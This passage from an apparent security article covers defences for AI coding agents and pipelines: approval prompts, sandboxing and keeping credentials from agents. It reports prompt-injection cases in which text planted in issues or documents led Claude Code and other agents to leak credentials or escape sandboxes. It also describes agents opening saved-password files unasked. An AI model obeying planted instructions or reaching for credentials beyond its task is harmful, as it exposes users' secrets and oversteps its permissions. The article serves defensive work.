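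Attackers can also send stolen data out through permitted addresses. The malicious Trivy action could upload secrets to GitHub, which most pipelines have to reach. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that in August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference got Claude Code to leak data through an allowed domain. They also found that Gemini CLI could run an attacker's code before its sandbox started.

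The software that enforces the rule can also have flaws. According to SC Media, Tenet's attack on Claude Desktop used a document containing a token from the attacker's more permissive environment. When the victim asked Claude to analyse the document, the network gateway accepted that token as if it belonged to the victim, so data could leave the sandbox. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

The Cloudflare attack is harder to fix in this way, because there the permitted address was also the target.

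### When approval becomes routine

Human approval can stop almost any harmful action if the person recognises it, but the number of decisions makes careful review difficult. If the tea shop's agent runs 200 commands a day and an engineer spends 15 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 50 minutes. The work is fairly dull, and after a few weeks the engineer will probably be approving commands much faster. Attackers also choose commands that look reasonable.

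An engineer may trust a suggestion more because the company's own assistant made it. Trent describes an intrusion at a software company, reported by Google's Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole tokens once installed. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories. It's unclear from the account whether anyone approved the installation, but an approval prompt would have shown a recommendation from a familiar tool.

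Approval works better for rare actions with serious consequences, such as publishing a release. With npm's staged releases, the maintainer approves each release at npm, outside the agent's session, and must pass a 2FA check that neither an agent nor a thief with the token should be able to complete. Under this system, Cline's maintainers would have been asked to approve a release that none of them had prepared, which would have been suspicious even if they had not read the code.

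Approval would be weaker protection against a malicious change inside a release that the maintainers expected. Somebody would have to inspect the package first, and few small teams have time to do that for every version. Approval also doesn't help with tools that the prompts don't cover, which could be the case with the Cloudflare connection.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent can't misuse or give away a token it can't read. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists accidental leaks alongside deliberate attacks. In its example, someone asks an agent to set up GitHub access, and the agent opens a file of saved passwords "to save you a step". The PocketOS agent did something similar, with worse results.

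Apache Magpie runs the agent in a sandbox and starts it through a small program that clears tokens from the agent's environment. Endor Labs recommends a check that runs whenever an agent tries to open a file likely to contain credentials. It notes that this check can't stop an attack that runs while the agent is starting up, before the check has loaded, so it also recommends controlling what the agent inherits from the computer's environment.

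Blocking an agent from the standard credential folders also stops it from doing jobs that need the tokens in them, unless a separate program holds the tokens and makes approved requests for the agent. The block may also miss tokens that developers have left elsewhere. PocketOS's token was in an ordinary file unrelated to the task, so the block would probably not have hidden it. In the Cloudflare attack, the agent didn't need to find a token because an engineer had already connected the agent to the account.

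### What has become the default

The registries have done the most to build protection into default settings. But npm's new defaults, like GitHub's June change to the build cache, mostly protect tokens and packages, so they would have helped Cline far more than they would help a company facing Tenet's Cloudflare attack.

Protection for agents depends more on the individual team. The MCP specification recommends human control but doesn't require a particular method, and the National Security Agency's guidance on MCP is advisory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, now has a top ten for agent skills. Trent reports that the list covers malicious skills, excessive permissions and weak isolation. In December, CISA and other agencies advised companies on attackers who use their own agents. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that such attackers give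 up stealth for speed. This could make them easier to detect, but it also leaves less time to revoke a stolen token.

Default settings matter because many teams copy them. The Black Hat researchers attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, text planted in an issue led to the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The vendors had shipped similar default configurations to customers, so customers who never changed a setting could have the same weakness. Anthropic released several patches while the researchers were still reporting the problem. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread attacks when the research became public.
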